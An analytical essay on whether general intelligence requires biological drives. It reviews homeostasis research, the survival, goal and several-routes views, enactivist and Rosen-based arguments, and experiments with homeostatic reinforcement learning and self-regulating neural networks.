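# Does Intelligence Require Biological Drives?

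## What is meant by drives, goals and intelligence

A biological drive is an internal state, such as hunger or thirst, that signals a bodily need and pushes an animal to meet it. Before computers, every known intelligent thing was an animal with such drives. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), biology and philosophy disagree about what this implies. Some hold that general intelligence, the ability to learn and do well at almost any kind of task, must develop from the effort to stay alive. Others think that it requires goals, but not necessarily goals related to survival, or that animals became intelligent in one of several possible ways. Part of the disagreement is about words, because researchers often mean different things by "drive", "goal" and especially "intelligence".

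### Need, drive, goal and reward

When a mouse goes a day without water, its blood becomes too concentrated. Its body works properly only while the balance of water and dissolved substances stays within narrow limits. The shortage of water is a *need*. The concentration that the body tends to restore is a *set point*, and keeping such internal conditions within the range that life requires is *homeostasis*. Much of homeostasis involves no behaviour. For example, when the blood becomes too concentrated, the brain releases vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys excrete less water (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021, *Predicting changes in osmolality*). But the kidneys can only slow the loss. To replace the lost water, the mouse has to drink, and the internal state that gets it to drink, thirst, is a *drive*.

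Need and drive normally occur together, but experimenters can produce a drive without the need. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) used light to activate thirst-promoting neurons in four mice that were not short of water. The mice made 508 licks on average, compared with 3 for controls. In a similar test with hunger neurons, the drive to eat continued after the stimulation ended. Well-fed mice whose hunger neurons had been stimulated for an hour before food was available then ate almost as much as mice do after an overnight fast.

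Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, found that different cells carry need and motivation. They defined need as the present deficit plus whatever change the animal can predict, and motivation as need that builds up, once food is within reach, until it crosses a threshold and behaviour starts. They then recorded both groups of neurons in hungry mice. As soon as a mouse set off to look for food, before it had eaten anything, activity fell in the "need" cells and rose in the "motivation" cells. When the experimenters put the food out of reach, the "need" cells became more active and the "motivation" cells did not change. Each test used only four to six mice, but the pattern fitted the model well.

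A thermostat has a set point, say 20 degrees, and corrects departures from it, much as a mouse's body does. But a cold room doesn't harm the thermostat, so it has no needs and therefore no drive.

A *goal* is an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, whatever the origin of that organisation. *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak's notes on a 2016 essay by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton, records a test that Sutton took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Under this test, a system has a goal when its outcomes are a more useful guide to its behaviour than its mechanism is. Someone living in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, although a technician repairing it does better to think about the wiring. The test is easy to meet, so even a thermostat has a goal, though a very small one.

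A chess program is a clear example of something that has a goal but no needs. Its moves are organised to bring about checkmate, which it reaches by different means in every game. It has no internal supply that can run low and no set point to return to, and losing does it no harm.

Some chess programs learn to play from *reward*, a number that represents how good an outcome was, for example 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. These values stay the same from one game to the next. In an animal, the value of an outcome depends on the state of the body. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), a review by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, describes an experiment in which rats learned that a lever appearing through the wall meant a mouthful of disgustingly salty water, and they shrank from it. Drugs then put the rats into a state of salt depletion they had never experienced. The next time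 the lever appeared, they jumped on it and licked it, before they had tasted the salt again.

A learner can also generate its own reward for things that have nothing to do with the body, such as meeting something new or getting better at predicting what comes next. This kind of reward is called *intrinsic motivation*. A mouse with a full water bottle will still explore a new cage, and a programmer can give a chess program a bonus for trying unfamiliar positions.

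### A drive that works and a drive that is felt

On Berridge's account, hunger and thirst act mainly by making food and water more attractive. From about 1900 to the 1970s, psychologists mostly thought that a drive such as thirst was an unpleasant state and that reward was relief from it. Berridge describes evidence against this theory. Dogs that received their full daily calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and soon became obese. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where milk went straight into their stomachs, but ran to a place where they could drink it. Rats would also work to switch on brain electrodes that made them start eating, which makes little sense if the urge to eat is simply something to escape from.

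Whether a drive can work with no feeling at all is harder to settle. In an experiment by Berridge and two colleagues, thirsty people saw happy or angry faces flashed too briefly for them to report. They poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after neutral ones, and less after angry faces, but their ratings of their own mood did not change. Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues (2012), in *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence*, doubt that the faces went unseen. In the visibility check, people chose between two faces with the same expression, so it did not test whether they could tell happy from angry. The experimenters also did not ask participants how thirsty they felt just before they drank.

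The objection is a good one, and the experiment does not show that motivation can be wholly unconscious. But for the question about intelligence, the working drive is what matters. A robot that turned towards the nearest socket when its battery ran low would have a drive in the working sense, though an engineered one. Researchers could study how that drive affected the robot's intelligence without first deciding whether it felt anything.

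### Three definitions of intelligence

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world" (McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*). Because the definition covers only the computational part, it excludes muscles, money and metabolism, even though they also help an animal achieve its goals. It takes the goals themselves as given. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he tied intelligence to the ability to do certain things, whether the doer is a human, a Martian or a mechanism. On this definition, a drive is at most one way for a system to get a goal, so accepting the definition means at least partly rejecting the survival view.

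Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what expert definitions had in common and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into mathematics. An agent π acts in an environment μ and receives observations and rewards in return. Its intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where V is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments in which total reward is bounded, and simple environments count for more than complicated ones.

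This measure has a goal built into it. Legg and Hutter argue that an agent with no objective might perhaps be intelligent in the abstract, but nobody could observe its intelligence and it would make no practical difference. That is a reason to include a goal when measuring intelligence, but it leaves open whether something could be intelligent without one. The goal also comes from outside the agent, because the environment provides the reward. Legg and Hutter borrowed this approach from animal testing, where the experimenter cannot explain the task to a rat and rewards it with food instead. Food works because rats get hungry, whereas the formal agent pursues reward because it is defined to do so. A defender of the survival view can fairly object that this doesn't explain why a system should pursue anything, which is the point in dispute. Sutton sees less of a gap. In a conversation published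 by AIhub, he accepted as "not unfair" the summary that an agent trying to maximise reward in a general enough setting will become generally intelligent.

The third definition is based on survival. In *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (artificial general intelligence), Bruiger (2021) writes, "Biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive." Legg and Hutter discuss a related definition from the psychologist Anne Anastasi, who describes intelligence as the combination of abilities that people need for survival and advancement in a particular culture. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) also includes "the mental ability to sustain successful life". Bruiger goes much further than Anastasi. On his definition, every living thing is intelligent, even reflexes and instincts count as intelligence, and a machine has only the borrowed intelligence of its makers unless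 it is in effect an organism. Legg and Hutter had warned that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of intelligence, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth.

If intelligence is defined as the ability to survive, then it requires a stake in survival by definition. The question is substantive only if "intelligence" means something that could in principle exist without drives, such as the broad competence that McCarthy and Legg and Hutter had in mind. Under that definition the answer is still open, because it may turn out that only systems with something to lose become broadly competent.

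*On a Functional Definition of Intelligence* (2023) borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: a zoologist's definition of swimming does not help in studying submarines, and definitions drawn from animals may be no more useful for machines. Bruiger answers that birds and aeroplanes share more than aerodynamics, because the flight of both serves a creature's motive, the intention to get from one place to another. He is right about why people build aeroplanes, but that motive belongs to the builders and passengers, and an aeroplane can fly without having a motive itself.

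### Where intelligence came from and what it requires

People who say that intelligence comes from drives may be making a historical claim, a design claim or a claim of necessity. Evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The historical claim is that intelligence evolved in animals to serve hunger, thirst, fear and other drives. Hardly anyone in this dispute denies it. Bruiger adds that in stable conditions natural selection favours automatic skills that use few resources. General intelligence needs a lot of resource-intensive brain tissue, so it should evolve only where conditions keep changing.

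The design claim is that giving a machine drives is a good way to make it intelligent. Engineers can test this by building machines with and without drives and comparing the results. The claim could be true even if other methods also work. McCarthy described two lines of AI research, one imitating human psychology or physiology and the other starting from the problems the world presents. He expected both to succeed eventually, but wrote in 2007, "It is a race, but both racers seem to be walking."

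The necessity claim, that nothing without drives could have general intelligence, is much stronger, and no number of intelligent animals can establish it. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that an intelligent agent does not have to be an organism just because all existing ones are, a premise many people would now dispute. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, calls human intelligence "a sample of one" and proposes a test to separate its essential features from its accidental ones. A feature counts as a requirement only if any system lacking it would fail across some substantial class of tasks. Thirst, in the literal sense of a craving for water, plainly fails that test, but it is harder to say whether some more abstract form of thirst would pass.

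A single clear counterexample would refute the claim that intelligence requires biological drives, and large language models are the obvious candidates, so it matters how developers train them. In *pretraining*, the model reads some text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the actual next token would have got a higher probability, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Ma and Narayanan point out that a purely predictive model doesn't rank outcomes as better or worse. Such a ranking comes in with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. The reward may reflect which answers people prefer when they compare them, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether code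 passes its tests. Neither stage requires the model to keep any internal quantity within limits to continue existing. Experiments are needed to find out whether training nevertheless produces something like a drive.

The *survival view* is that general intelligence requires drives rooted in a system's own continued existence. In its strict form, the system must be alive, meaning that it continuously makes and maintains itself (biologists call this autopoiesis). Engineered needs, such as a robot's need to keep its battery charged, are enough for the design form.

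On the *goal view*, intelligence needs goals or values, because without them a system has no reason to do one thing rather than another. Those goals do not have to concern survival, and they can come from a programmer, a training process or a user's request.

The *several-routes view* is that different kinds of optimisation can produce intelligence. Natural selection acting on animals with needs is one, and training on human text is perhaps another. On this view, drives help to explain how animals became intelligent and may shape the kind of intelligence they have, but intelligence in general does not require drives.

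## The view that intelligence depends on being alive

A living cell has to keep rebuilding itself, or it falls apart. According to the strict form of the survival view, intelligence grows out of this need and cannot exist without it.

1. A living thing must keep producing itself or perish.
2. So some things are good for it and others are bad.
3. So it has a standpoint, from which some facts matter and most do not.
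4. Without a standpoint, a system cannot tell what is relevant in an open world, where nobody has drawn up a list of the facts that count.

On this view, general intelligence has to cope with an open world, so only a living thing could have it. Different people supplied different parts of the argument, and one founder of the tradition rejected the inference that things can be good or bad for an organism because it produces itself.

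### How a cell comes to have a standpoint

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word *autopoiesis* for this self-production. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes how it works in a free-living cell, whose main product is the cell itself. Metabolism produces the cell's proteins, fats and nucleic acids. The proteins must fold into the right shapes to work, and they fold correctly only in a fluid whose composition stays within narrow limits. The cell maintains that composition by moving nutrients, salts and waste through its membrane. The membrane and its pumps are made of those same fats and folded proteins.

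The philosopher Hans Jonas had already concluded from this in 1966 that an organism, unlike a stone, soon stops existing if it stops taking in matter and energy. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". The organism has some freedom because its own organisation determines what it does, and the freedom is needful because the organism can never stop taking in matter and energy. Jaeger contrasts this with an algorithm, which uses no energy to persist. Someone can store it, erase it and load it again, and it will work exactly as before.

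Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, quote an example from the philosopher Evan Thompson. He belongs to the enactive school, which holds that organisms bring forth a meaningful world by acting in it. Some bacteria tumble until they happen to face a direction with more sugar, then swim forward. Sucrose is the same molecule whether or not bacteria are around, but it is food only for something whose metabolism can use it. Thompson concludes that the bacterium's world has a "surplus of significance" over the merely physical one.

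A standpoint in this sense need not involve experience. The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Mark Solms also tie the mind to life, but their claim is about consciousness. Solms, for example, traces conscious feeling to the regulation of bodily needs. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (Bekkers and Ciaunica, 2026) treats self-producing life as the necessary physical sign of a conscious subject. Even if all these claims are true, a machine could still be highly intelligent, as long as intelligence does not require consciousness.

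### Whether self-production makes anything good or bad

Maturana would not have agreed with Thompson about the bacterium. According to Villalobos and Ward, he thought that biologists should describe living things as they describe the rest of nature, without goals, purposes or norms. He even denied that an organism, considered as a closed loop of sensing and moving, has an inside and an outside, because only an observer draws that line. Villalobos and Ward agree that the loop cannot give the bacterium a goal, as Thompson wants it to, because a loop has no starting point and is not directed at anything. If sensing guides the bacterium's movement, and movement changes what it senses, nothing in the loop itself marks out the sugar as the goal.

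Thompson's side can reply that the bacterium responds to only some parts of its surroundings, and that those parts keep it going. But the same is true of a candle flame. Oxygen keeps it burning and nitrogen makes no difference to it, yet nobody thinks a flame values oxygen. Jaeger would say that a flame is not autopoietic, because it does not build the structures that channel its energy. That is true, but it does not explain why building such structures should make anything good or bad.

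Di Paolo (2005) had given a better answer ten years before the objection was made. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, he argued that self-production alone is all or nothing, because a system either still produces itself or no longer does. If a cell simply lasts until some shock destroys it, nothing gets better or worse for it before then. He therefore added *adaptivity*, a system's ability to detect that it is drifting towards the limit of what it can survive and to act to reverse the drift. A bacterium does this when it changes direction as the sugar thins out, whereas a flame short of oxygen burns lower and does nothing about it.

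Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe such additions as extensions of the original theory, and perhaps departures from it. They also give weight to *precariousness*, which means that each process in an organism would run down if the others stopped supporting it.

Adaptivity repairs the argument, but machines can be adaptive too. A robot that heads for its charger as its battery runs down is detecting a drift towards a limit and correcting it, without producing any part of itself. An enactivist would answer that the limit isn't really the robot's own, because a robot with a flat battery is intact and can be recharged, whereas a starved cell is dead. That difference is real, but so far it gives no reason to expect the robot to learn less or plan worse. Barrett found a similar gap when he examined what enactivists mean by value. In his account, adaptivity helps to connect an organism's making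 of itself with its making sense of the world, but it remains unclear what value is and what it contributes to that process.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, distinguished three meanings of metabolism in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (1999). In the weakest sense, metabolism is dependence on energy, which every running computer has. In the middle sense, a system has its own supply of energy that it must collect and budget, as some robots could. In the strongest sense, a system uses energy to build and maintain its own body through interlocking exchanges of some complexity, which excludes computer programs and ordinary robots. Boden was asking what should count as alive, but her distinction is useful here too. The middle sense looks sufficient for things to go better or worse for a system and for the system to act on the difference. If so, the first half of the argument supports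 the design form of the survival view, in which engineered needs are enough, at least as well as it supports the strict form.

Having needs is also different from having a standpoint. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) contrasts a reinforcement learner, whose estimate of value is "an arbitrary learned scalar", with a zebra, whose mortality is part of what its predictions are about. But a zebra runs from a lion out of fear, not because it considers its mortality, and fear evolved because frightened ancestors left more offspring. Such mechanisms can operate without the corresponding need, as thirst did in the mice whose neurons experimenters activated with light. They also do not always favour the individual's survival. Jaeger calls staying alive the primary goal of any organism, but grants that some organisms sacrifice themselves for their offspring or relatives.

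An animal acts from moment to moment on valuations that usually track its survival. It did not choose them, just as a trained program did not choose its reward. Jaeger would reply that the program serves somebody else and the animal does not, because a programmer has purposes of his own and evolution has none. He is right, but whose goals they are is a separate matter from how intelligently the animal or the program pursues them.

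### What is relevant in an open world

The last step of the argument is the one that bears directly on intelligence, and it grew out of an old problem in AI. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noticed that a program that reasons about an action must also represent everything the action leaves unchanged, which is known as the *frame problem*. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) recounts how philosophers broadened it into the problem of choosing what to think about. In Daniel Dennett's version, a robot's spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, and it is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. A third robot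 sits outside the room, listing the facts it should ignore.

In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis, the philosopher John Haugeland illustrated the difficulty with a sentence from 1960: "The box was in the pen." A human translator knows that a box does not normally fit inside a fountain pen, so he or she chooses the word for a playpen. A program could store the sizes of boxes and pens and thousands of other facts about them, but it would still have to work out that size is the relevant fact. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm," the box might be tiny enough to fit inside a fountain pen. The number of combinations to check soon becomes unmanageable.

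Haugeland wrote that "the problem with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn", a line that *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* traces to a 1979 essay. He meant that people see at once what matters in a situation because they have something at stake in it. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) places him in a line of critics of technology that began with Hubert Dreyfus and drew on Martin Heidegger, who saw care as the basic character of human life.

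Haugeland's account does not fully support the survival view, though its defenders often treat him as an ally. He uses "giving a damn" to mean taking responsibility, at least in the interview. His example is a scientist who cares whether theory and observation agree, and who may one day have to give up the whole theory. This kind of responsibility does not require a risk of death. Haugeland also said he knew of no argument that the problem was unsolvable in principle. He thought the symbol-manipulating programs of his day had in fact failed, and that their deeper trouble was neglecting perception and skill. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies his ideas to large language models and concludes that understanding requires care and responsibility. Understanding on this account also requires commitment, but not metabolism.

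Jaeger connects relevance to being alive. He borrows a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a *small world*, such as chess, every problem has a starting position, a target and a definite set of steps that might connect them. In a *large world*, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and an agent has to work out what the problem is before it can solve it. Jaeger argues that an algorithm cannot do this because it would fall into a regress. To limit its search for a solution, it must know which aspects of the situation are relevant, but finding those is another search, which needs limits of its own, and so on. Organisms avoid this regress, he says, because their needs determine what is relevant, whereas an algorithm "cannot want or need anything, because it is not alive".

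Even a bacterium can deal with the problem, he adds, because it has evolved mechanisms that tell nutrients from toxins. But this example works against him. The bacterium avoids the regress because its receptors already respond to the right chemicals, not because it cares about its life and deduces that sugar is important. It has those receptors because countless bacteria with worse ones left fewer descendants, so selection settled the question of relevance in advance. If selection can do that, training might too. Text about boxes, pens and microfilm tends to continue differently depending on which pen the author had in mind, so a language model that learns to predict it well has to use size in the right places, even though nobody has written down that size matters. Current language models, which are not alive, routinely resolve sentences like the one in Haugeland's example, including the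 microfilm version.

Jaeger could say that all the text in the world is still a small world, because its format is fixed beforehand. But then the standard example of a large-world problem has a solution inside a small world, and the distinction is no longer much use for judging what machines can do. The problem remains, though. *ProRAC* (2025) tested language models on questions about sequences of actions. The models sometimes lost track of the state of an object, overlooked the indirect effects of an action, or ignored conditions in the description they were given. The first of these errors is close to the original frame problem. Such errors show that the models' sense of relevance is unreliable, but not that only a living thing could have one, and the cases the models get right count against that claim.

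Life is therefore one source of relevance, and historically the first. The argument would need some further premise to make it the only one.

### Whether a computer could simulate a living thing

The further premise might be that computers cannot reproduce the organisation of life at all. Jaeger stresses how different living things and computers are. A cell's genome codes for the enzymes that read it, and these enzymes work only after folding in a fluid that the whole cell regulates. The cell's "software" therefore makes the "hardware" that reads it, whereas a robot's program does not make the robot's sensors or arms.

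He grants that programs can imitate much of this. Computer models have produced self-producing patterns for decades, and the 1974 paper in which Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe presented autopoiesis in English included one. But he maintains that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. He relies here on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, author of *Life Itself* (1991), and omits the proof as too technical.

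Rosen's idea is that an organism contains the makers of all its own makers. Let *f* stand for metabolism, which turns materials *a* into products *b*. Enzymes carry out metabolism and wear out, so a repair process Φ has to use the products to restore *f*. Something must restore Φ too, and to avoid an endless series of repairers Rosen closed the circle with a further process β, which the products themselves supply:

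f(a) = b,  Φ(b) = f,  β(f) = Φ

Rosen called such a system "closed to efficient causation", after Aristotle's term for the cause that makes a thing. Each item in the circle depends on a whole to which it already belongs, which logicians call impredicativity. Rosen thought that one can describe a machine completely by combining descriptions of its separate parts, but that one cannot describe a circle of this kind in that way. He concluded that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could fully simulate an organism. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a recent defence of Rosen, reports a result by Juan-Carlos Letelier and colleagues that autopoietic systems are a special case of the systems Rosen described. If Rosen's proof worked, it would apply to every living cell.

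Rosen's argument probably does not work. Dominique Chu and Weng Kin Ho concluded in 2006 that it is wrong and that Rosen had left some of its central notions ill-defined. Circularity by itself does not prevent computation, since programmers routinely write functions that call themselves. In 2009 Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart expressed Rosen's closure in the lambda calculus, a notation in which functions can take other functions, or themselves, as inputs. A Turing machine can compute anything that can be computed in the lambda calculus. Mossio and his colleagues concluded that nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating this kind of closure, although a richer definition of life might raise new obstacles. Jaeger cites their work when he grants that programs can imitate autopoiesis, then cites Rosen for the claim that the imitation must fall short. Both claims can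 be true only if life involves something more than closure, and Jaeger does not say what that is or prove that it is uncomputable.

*Closing the Loop* (2024) makes a different objection to a later paper by Jaeger and colleagues. It agrees that ordinary algorithms cannot fully capture relevance, but criticizes them for considering only conventional computers and Turing machines and ignoring less conventional kinds of computation. If so, even a successful proof would apply only to the kinds of machines we have now. Jaeger himself limits his conclusion to the present "algorithmic framework" of AI research and predicts that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come out of a biological laboratory.

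Even if Rosen was right that every simulation of an organism leaves something out, one would still have to show that intelligence needs the missing part. A simulated calculator gives the right answers, even though a simulated stomach digests no food. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, it seems more like calculation than digestion. *From Maps to Metabolism* disputes this, arguing that computation exists only relative to an observer, so a program can have no norms of its own. That may be true, but a mathematician can still check whether a program's proof is valid, and the proof's validity does not depend on the program having norms.

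### Survival as a definition and as one goal among others

Some versions of the strict view avoid all these difficulties by making the link between life and intelligence a matter of definition. Maturana and Varela described living as a process of cognition. Bruiger's definition of intelligence has the same effect, and he adds that every species is by definition smart enough for its niche. Besides sounding odd, a definition based on survival cannot explain what a physicist can do and a bacterium cannot, since both are alive and both belong to species that have survived until now. That difference is what people want to understand when they ask about general intelligence.

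Jaeger does not go this far. He calls bacteria agents but says this basic kind of agency requires no cognition. However, his list of what makes up general intelligence, taken from Herbert Roitblat, includes "autonomously defining and adjusting goals", and he counts a goal as a system's own only if it arises from self-manufacture. A machine that nobody would call alive must therefore fail on this item, however well it performs. The other disputed items, such as using common sense and coping with ambiguity, are testable abilities. He wrote in 2023 that there had been very little progress on them in seventy years, but current language models do both far better than his argument would lead one to expect.

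*Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* notes the irony that philosophers once denied that animals had minds because animals could not do things like mathematics, but now that machines can calculate, many deny that machines have minds because they lack the emotions and senses we share with animals. Anyone can choose a definition of mind that excludes machines, but that choice doesn't help us predict what machines will be able to do.

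Ma and Narayanan answer the survival view more directly. They describe survival as "just a difficult and long-spanning goal" in a world that keeps changing. They argue that animals needed intelligence because survival was so hard, and that another goal of comparable difficulty, in a sufficiently complex environment, could require it just as well. They were responding in part to the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who sees rational thought as rooted in the regulation of the body. The best-known evidence for that idea comes from his patients with brain damage.

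Survival differs from other goals because an organism that fails at it can no longer pursue anything. Defenders of the strict view will point to this difference, but it is not obvious why it should make an organism more intelligent. Evolution improves a species because the survivors reproduce, and an individual animal learns mostly from failures it survives. A chess program that learns from its losses improves in a similar way, although losing does it no harm.

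Survival has some unusual features that would be hard to copy. An organism has to keep surviving, and almost any fact about the world may one day affect whether it does. Nobody has to score the result, because organisms that do badly enough die. Ma and Narayanan's reply depends on someone finding another goal that is complex enough, and they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent artificial environment is hard to build. Bruiger thinks that reproducing the organism's condition would be hard as well. Natural selection works on whole bodies, so the equivalent for robots would mean destroying many generations of them, and a robot that existed for its own sake might not do what its makers wanted. A cheaper experiment is to give a machine something that can run out, such as battery charge, and see whether it becomes more intelligent.

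## Experiments with machines that have needs of their own

Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as an ability to achieve goals, with the goals supplied by the environment. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) object that attempts to build intelligent machines on this idea leave unanswered the crucial question of "whose goals?" They argue that in an unpredictable world, an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as its own overarching goal, as animals do. This applies the survival view to machine design by requiring that the machine have something to lose, even if it is not alive.

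Today's robots face few threats to their survival because people keep them powered and repaired. Man and Damasio propose building a robot from soft materials with embedded sensors. A cut through its "skin" would threaten the parts underneath, and the robot could detect the damage and start a repair. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* quotes their hope that "basic goals and values would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed". The robot might find ways to protect itself that no engineer had programmed, and this might lead to better thinking. Man and Damasio believe animals' higher cognition developed in a similar way, from resources that first served homeostasis.

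They predict that such machines would have an equivalent of feelings and work better across a range of environments. Only the second prediction is about intelligence, and engineers can test it without settling the first.

An engineer who builds a robot to protect its body has chosen the robot's goal, but the goal might still be the robot's own if neglecting it has consequences for the robot, whatever the engineer intended. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, use the word *vulnerability* for a circular version of this, in which an agent's internal states affect its ability to regulate those same states. The agent therefore becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. A robot is vulnerable in this sense if its motors weaken as its battery drains, but not if its battery level is only a number to keep high.

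### Turning needs into reward

To train a machine on its needs, engineers have to turn them into a reward. Many of the experiments use a method from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, who wanted to explain how animals learn to satisfy their needs. They treat the state of the body as a point in space, with one coordinate for each regulated quantity, such as blood sugar or temperature. The set point is another point in the same space. Drive is the distance between the two, and reward is the amount by which an outcome shortens that distance. In the simplest case, the distance is the ordinary one from school geometry:

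D(H) = √[(h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)² + …]

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the body's present state, the starred values are the set point, and K is the change a meal or drink makes.

Suppose an animal is 4 units short of energy and 3 units short of water. Its drive is √(16 + 9) = 5. A meal that supplies 2 units of energy lowers its drive to √(4 + 9), about 3.61, and the reward is the difference, 1.39. If the animal is just as thirsty but already has enough energy, its drive starts at 3. The same meal then takes it 2 units past its set point for energy, so its drive rises to 3.61 and the reward is −0.61, which makes the meal a punishment.

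Under the formula, one need also reduces the reward for meeting another. If the first animal had been hungry but not thirsty, the meal would have reduced its drive from 4 to 2, for a reward of 2, so its thirst made the food less rewarding. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in real animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

This resembles the old theory that reward is relief from a drive. That theory does not explain why the hungry rats Berridge described were in no hurry to get milk that went straight into their stomachs. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the brain calculates reward from an estimate, based on taste and smell, of how much a food will reduce drive, so food that bypasses the mouth gets an estimate of zero. But to explain why animals overeat very tasty food, they add a bonus that does not depend on drive, which means that even in their model homeostasis does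 not account for all of the reward of eating.

Their main mathematical result concerns agents that discount the future, which means that a reward counts for less the later it arrives. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value with every step of delay. Take any path through the body's possible states that starts with drive D₀ and ends at the set point, where drive is zero. Adding up the discounted rewards along the path gives

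total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ) × total discounted drive

The agent cannot change where it starts, so the path that brings the most reward is also the path with the least deviation from the set point. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent whose drive falls from 5 to 2 and then to 0 receives a reward of 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 4.8. If its drive first rises to 40 and then falls to 0, it receives −35 + 0.9 × 40 = 1. Without discounting, both paths would bring a reward of 5, and the agent would have no reason to avoid the dangerous one.

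So a learner can serve its body's needs just by pursuing reward. That does not mean needs make it a better learner, because the learning algorithm can be the same whether the reward comes from blood sugar or from winning at chess. Keramati and Gutkin also say that their theory does not yet cover rewards that are not tied to a set point, such as those from novelty or the company of others.

Drive and learning together produce anticipation, which a simple corrective mechanism lacks. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a daily injection of alcohol after a distinctive cue. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the same response.

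In another of their simulations, an agent started 30 units from its set point, not knowing which states were bad. In a million steps it never strayed more than 40 units from the set point, because every step away from it brought a small punishment. This answers part of Bruiger's worry that giving robots the organism's condition would mean destroying generations of them, since a machine with needs can learn to avoid death without dying.

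### A network that regulates its own learning

*Need is All You Need* (Man, Damasio and Neven, 2022) reports an early test of the idea that vulnerability makes a machine more adaptable. The paper criticises earlier "homeostatic" machines for regulating quantities that had no necessary connection with how the machine worked. In its design, the quantity at risk is a neural network's learning rate, which sets how strongly each example changes the network's internal numbers. The network hardly learns if the rate is too low, and if it is too high, new examples tend to overwrite what the network has learned from earlier ones.

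The network's task was to recognise handwritten digits. At regular intervals, for example every 100 images, it classified a digit and then either "ingested" or rejected it. Ingesting a digit changed the network's learning rate by a fixed step, down for digits from 0 to 4 and up for digits from 5 to 9, while rejecting it left the rate unchanged. To choose, the program simulated both options. It trained one version of the network on the most recent images at the changed rate and another at the old rate, and kept whichever rate gave better accuracy.

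The experimenters then repeatedly picked two digits at random and swapped their labels, so that, for example, every image of a 0 counted as a 9 and every 9 as a 0. Swapping 0 and 9 also reversed the two images' effects on the learning rate. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of change *concept shift*. Man and colleagues compared the self-regulating network with one whose learning rate was constant and one whose rate drifted randomly. They ran each version 20 times, and repeated the study with pictures of clothing instead of digits.

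With no swaps, the constant-rate network was the most accurate. The self-regulating network was slightly less accurate, and the gap stayed small up to about 10 swaps per epoch (one pass through the training images). At 500 swaps per epoch, roughly one every 100 images, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating one kept improving. The randomly varying network gave erratic results. In a further test with alternating calm and stormy periods, the self-regulating network had the best average accuracy. However, it raised its learning rate in the stormy periods and hardly lowered it afterwards, which may explain why it did relatively poorly in some later calm periods.

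Man and colleagues see this as the advantage of having "skin in the game". But an adjustable learning rate might explain the whole effect. When the labels change every hundred images, a network has to forget quickly, and a high learning rate helps it do so. At 500 swaps per epoch, the self-regulating network's rate climbed and then levelled off. A network with its rate fixed at that higher level from the beginning might have done just as well, but the constant-rate networks in the experiment kept the rate at which all the networks started.

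Man and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their network with Adam, a standard method that automatically adjusts the size of each update. They suggest that such methods are unsuitable when the labels keep shifting, because they accumulate past information that no longer applies. That is plausible, but they would need to run the comparison to find out.

The random network shows that varying the rate is not enough by itself. But it lacked both the effects of the digits and the trial on recent images, which the self-regulating network had. A better control would choose at random whether to try a higher or a lower rate, and keep the change only if it did better in the trial. If that network matched the self-regulating one, vulnerability to the digits would have contributed nothing.

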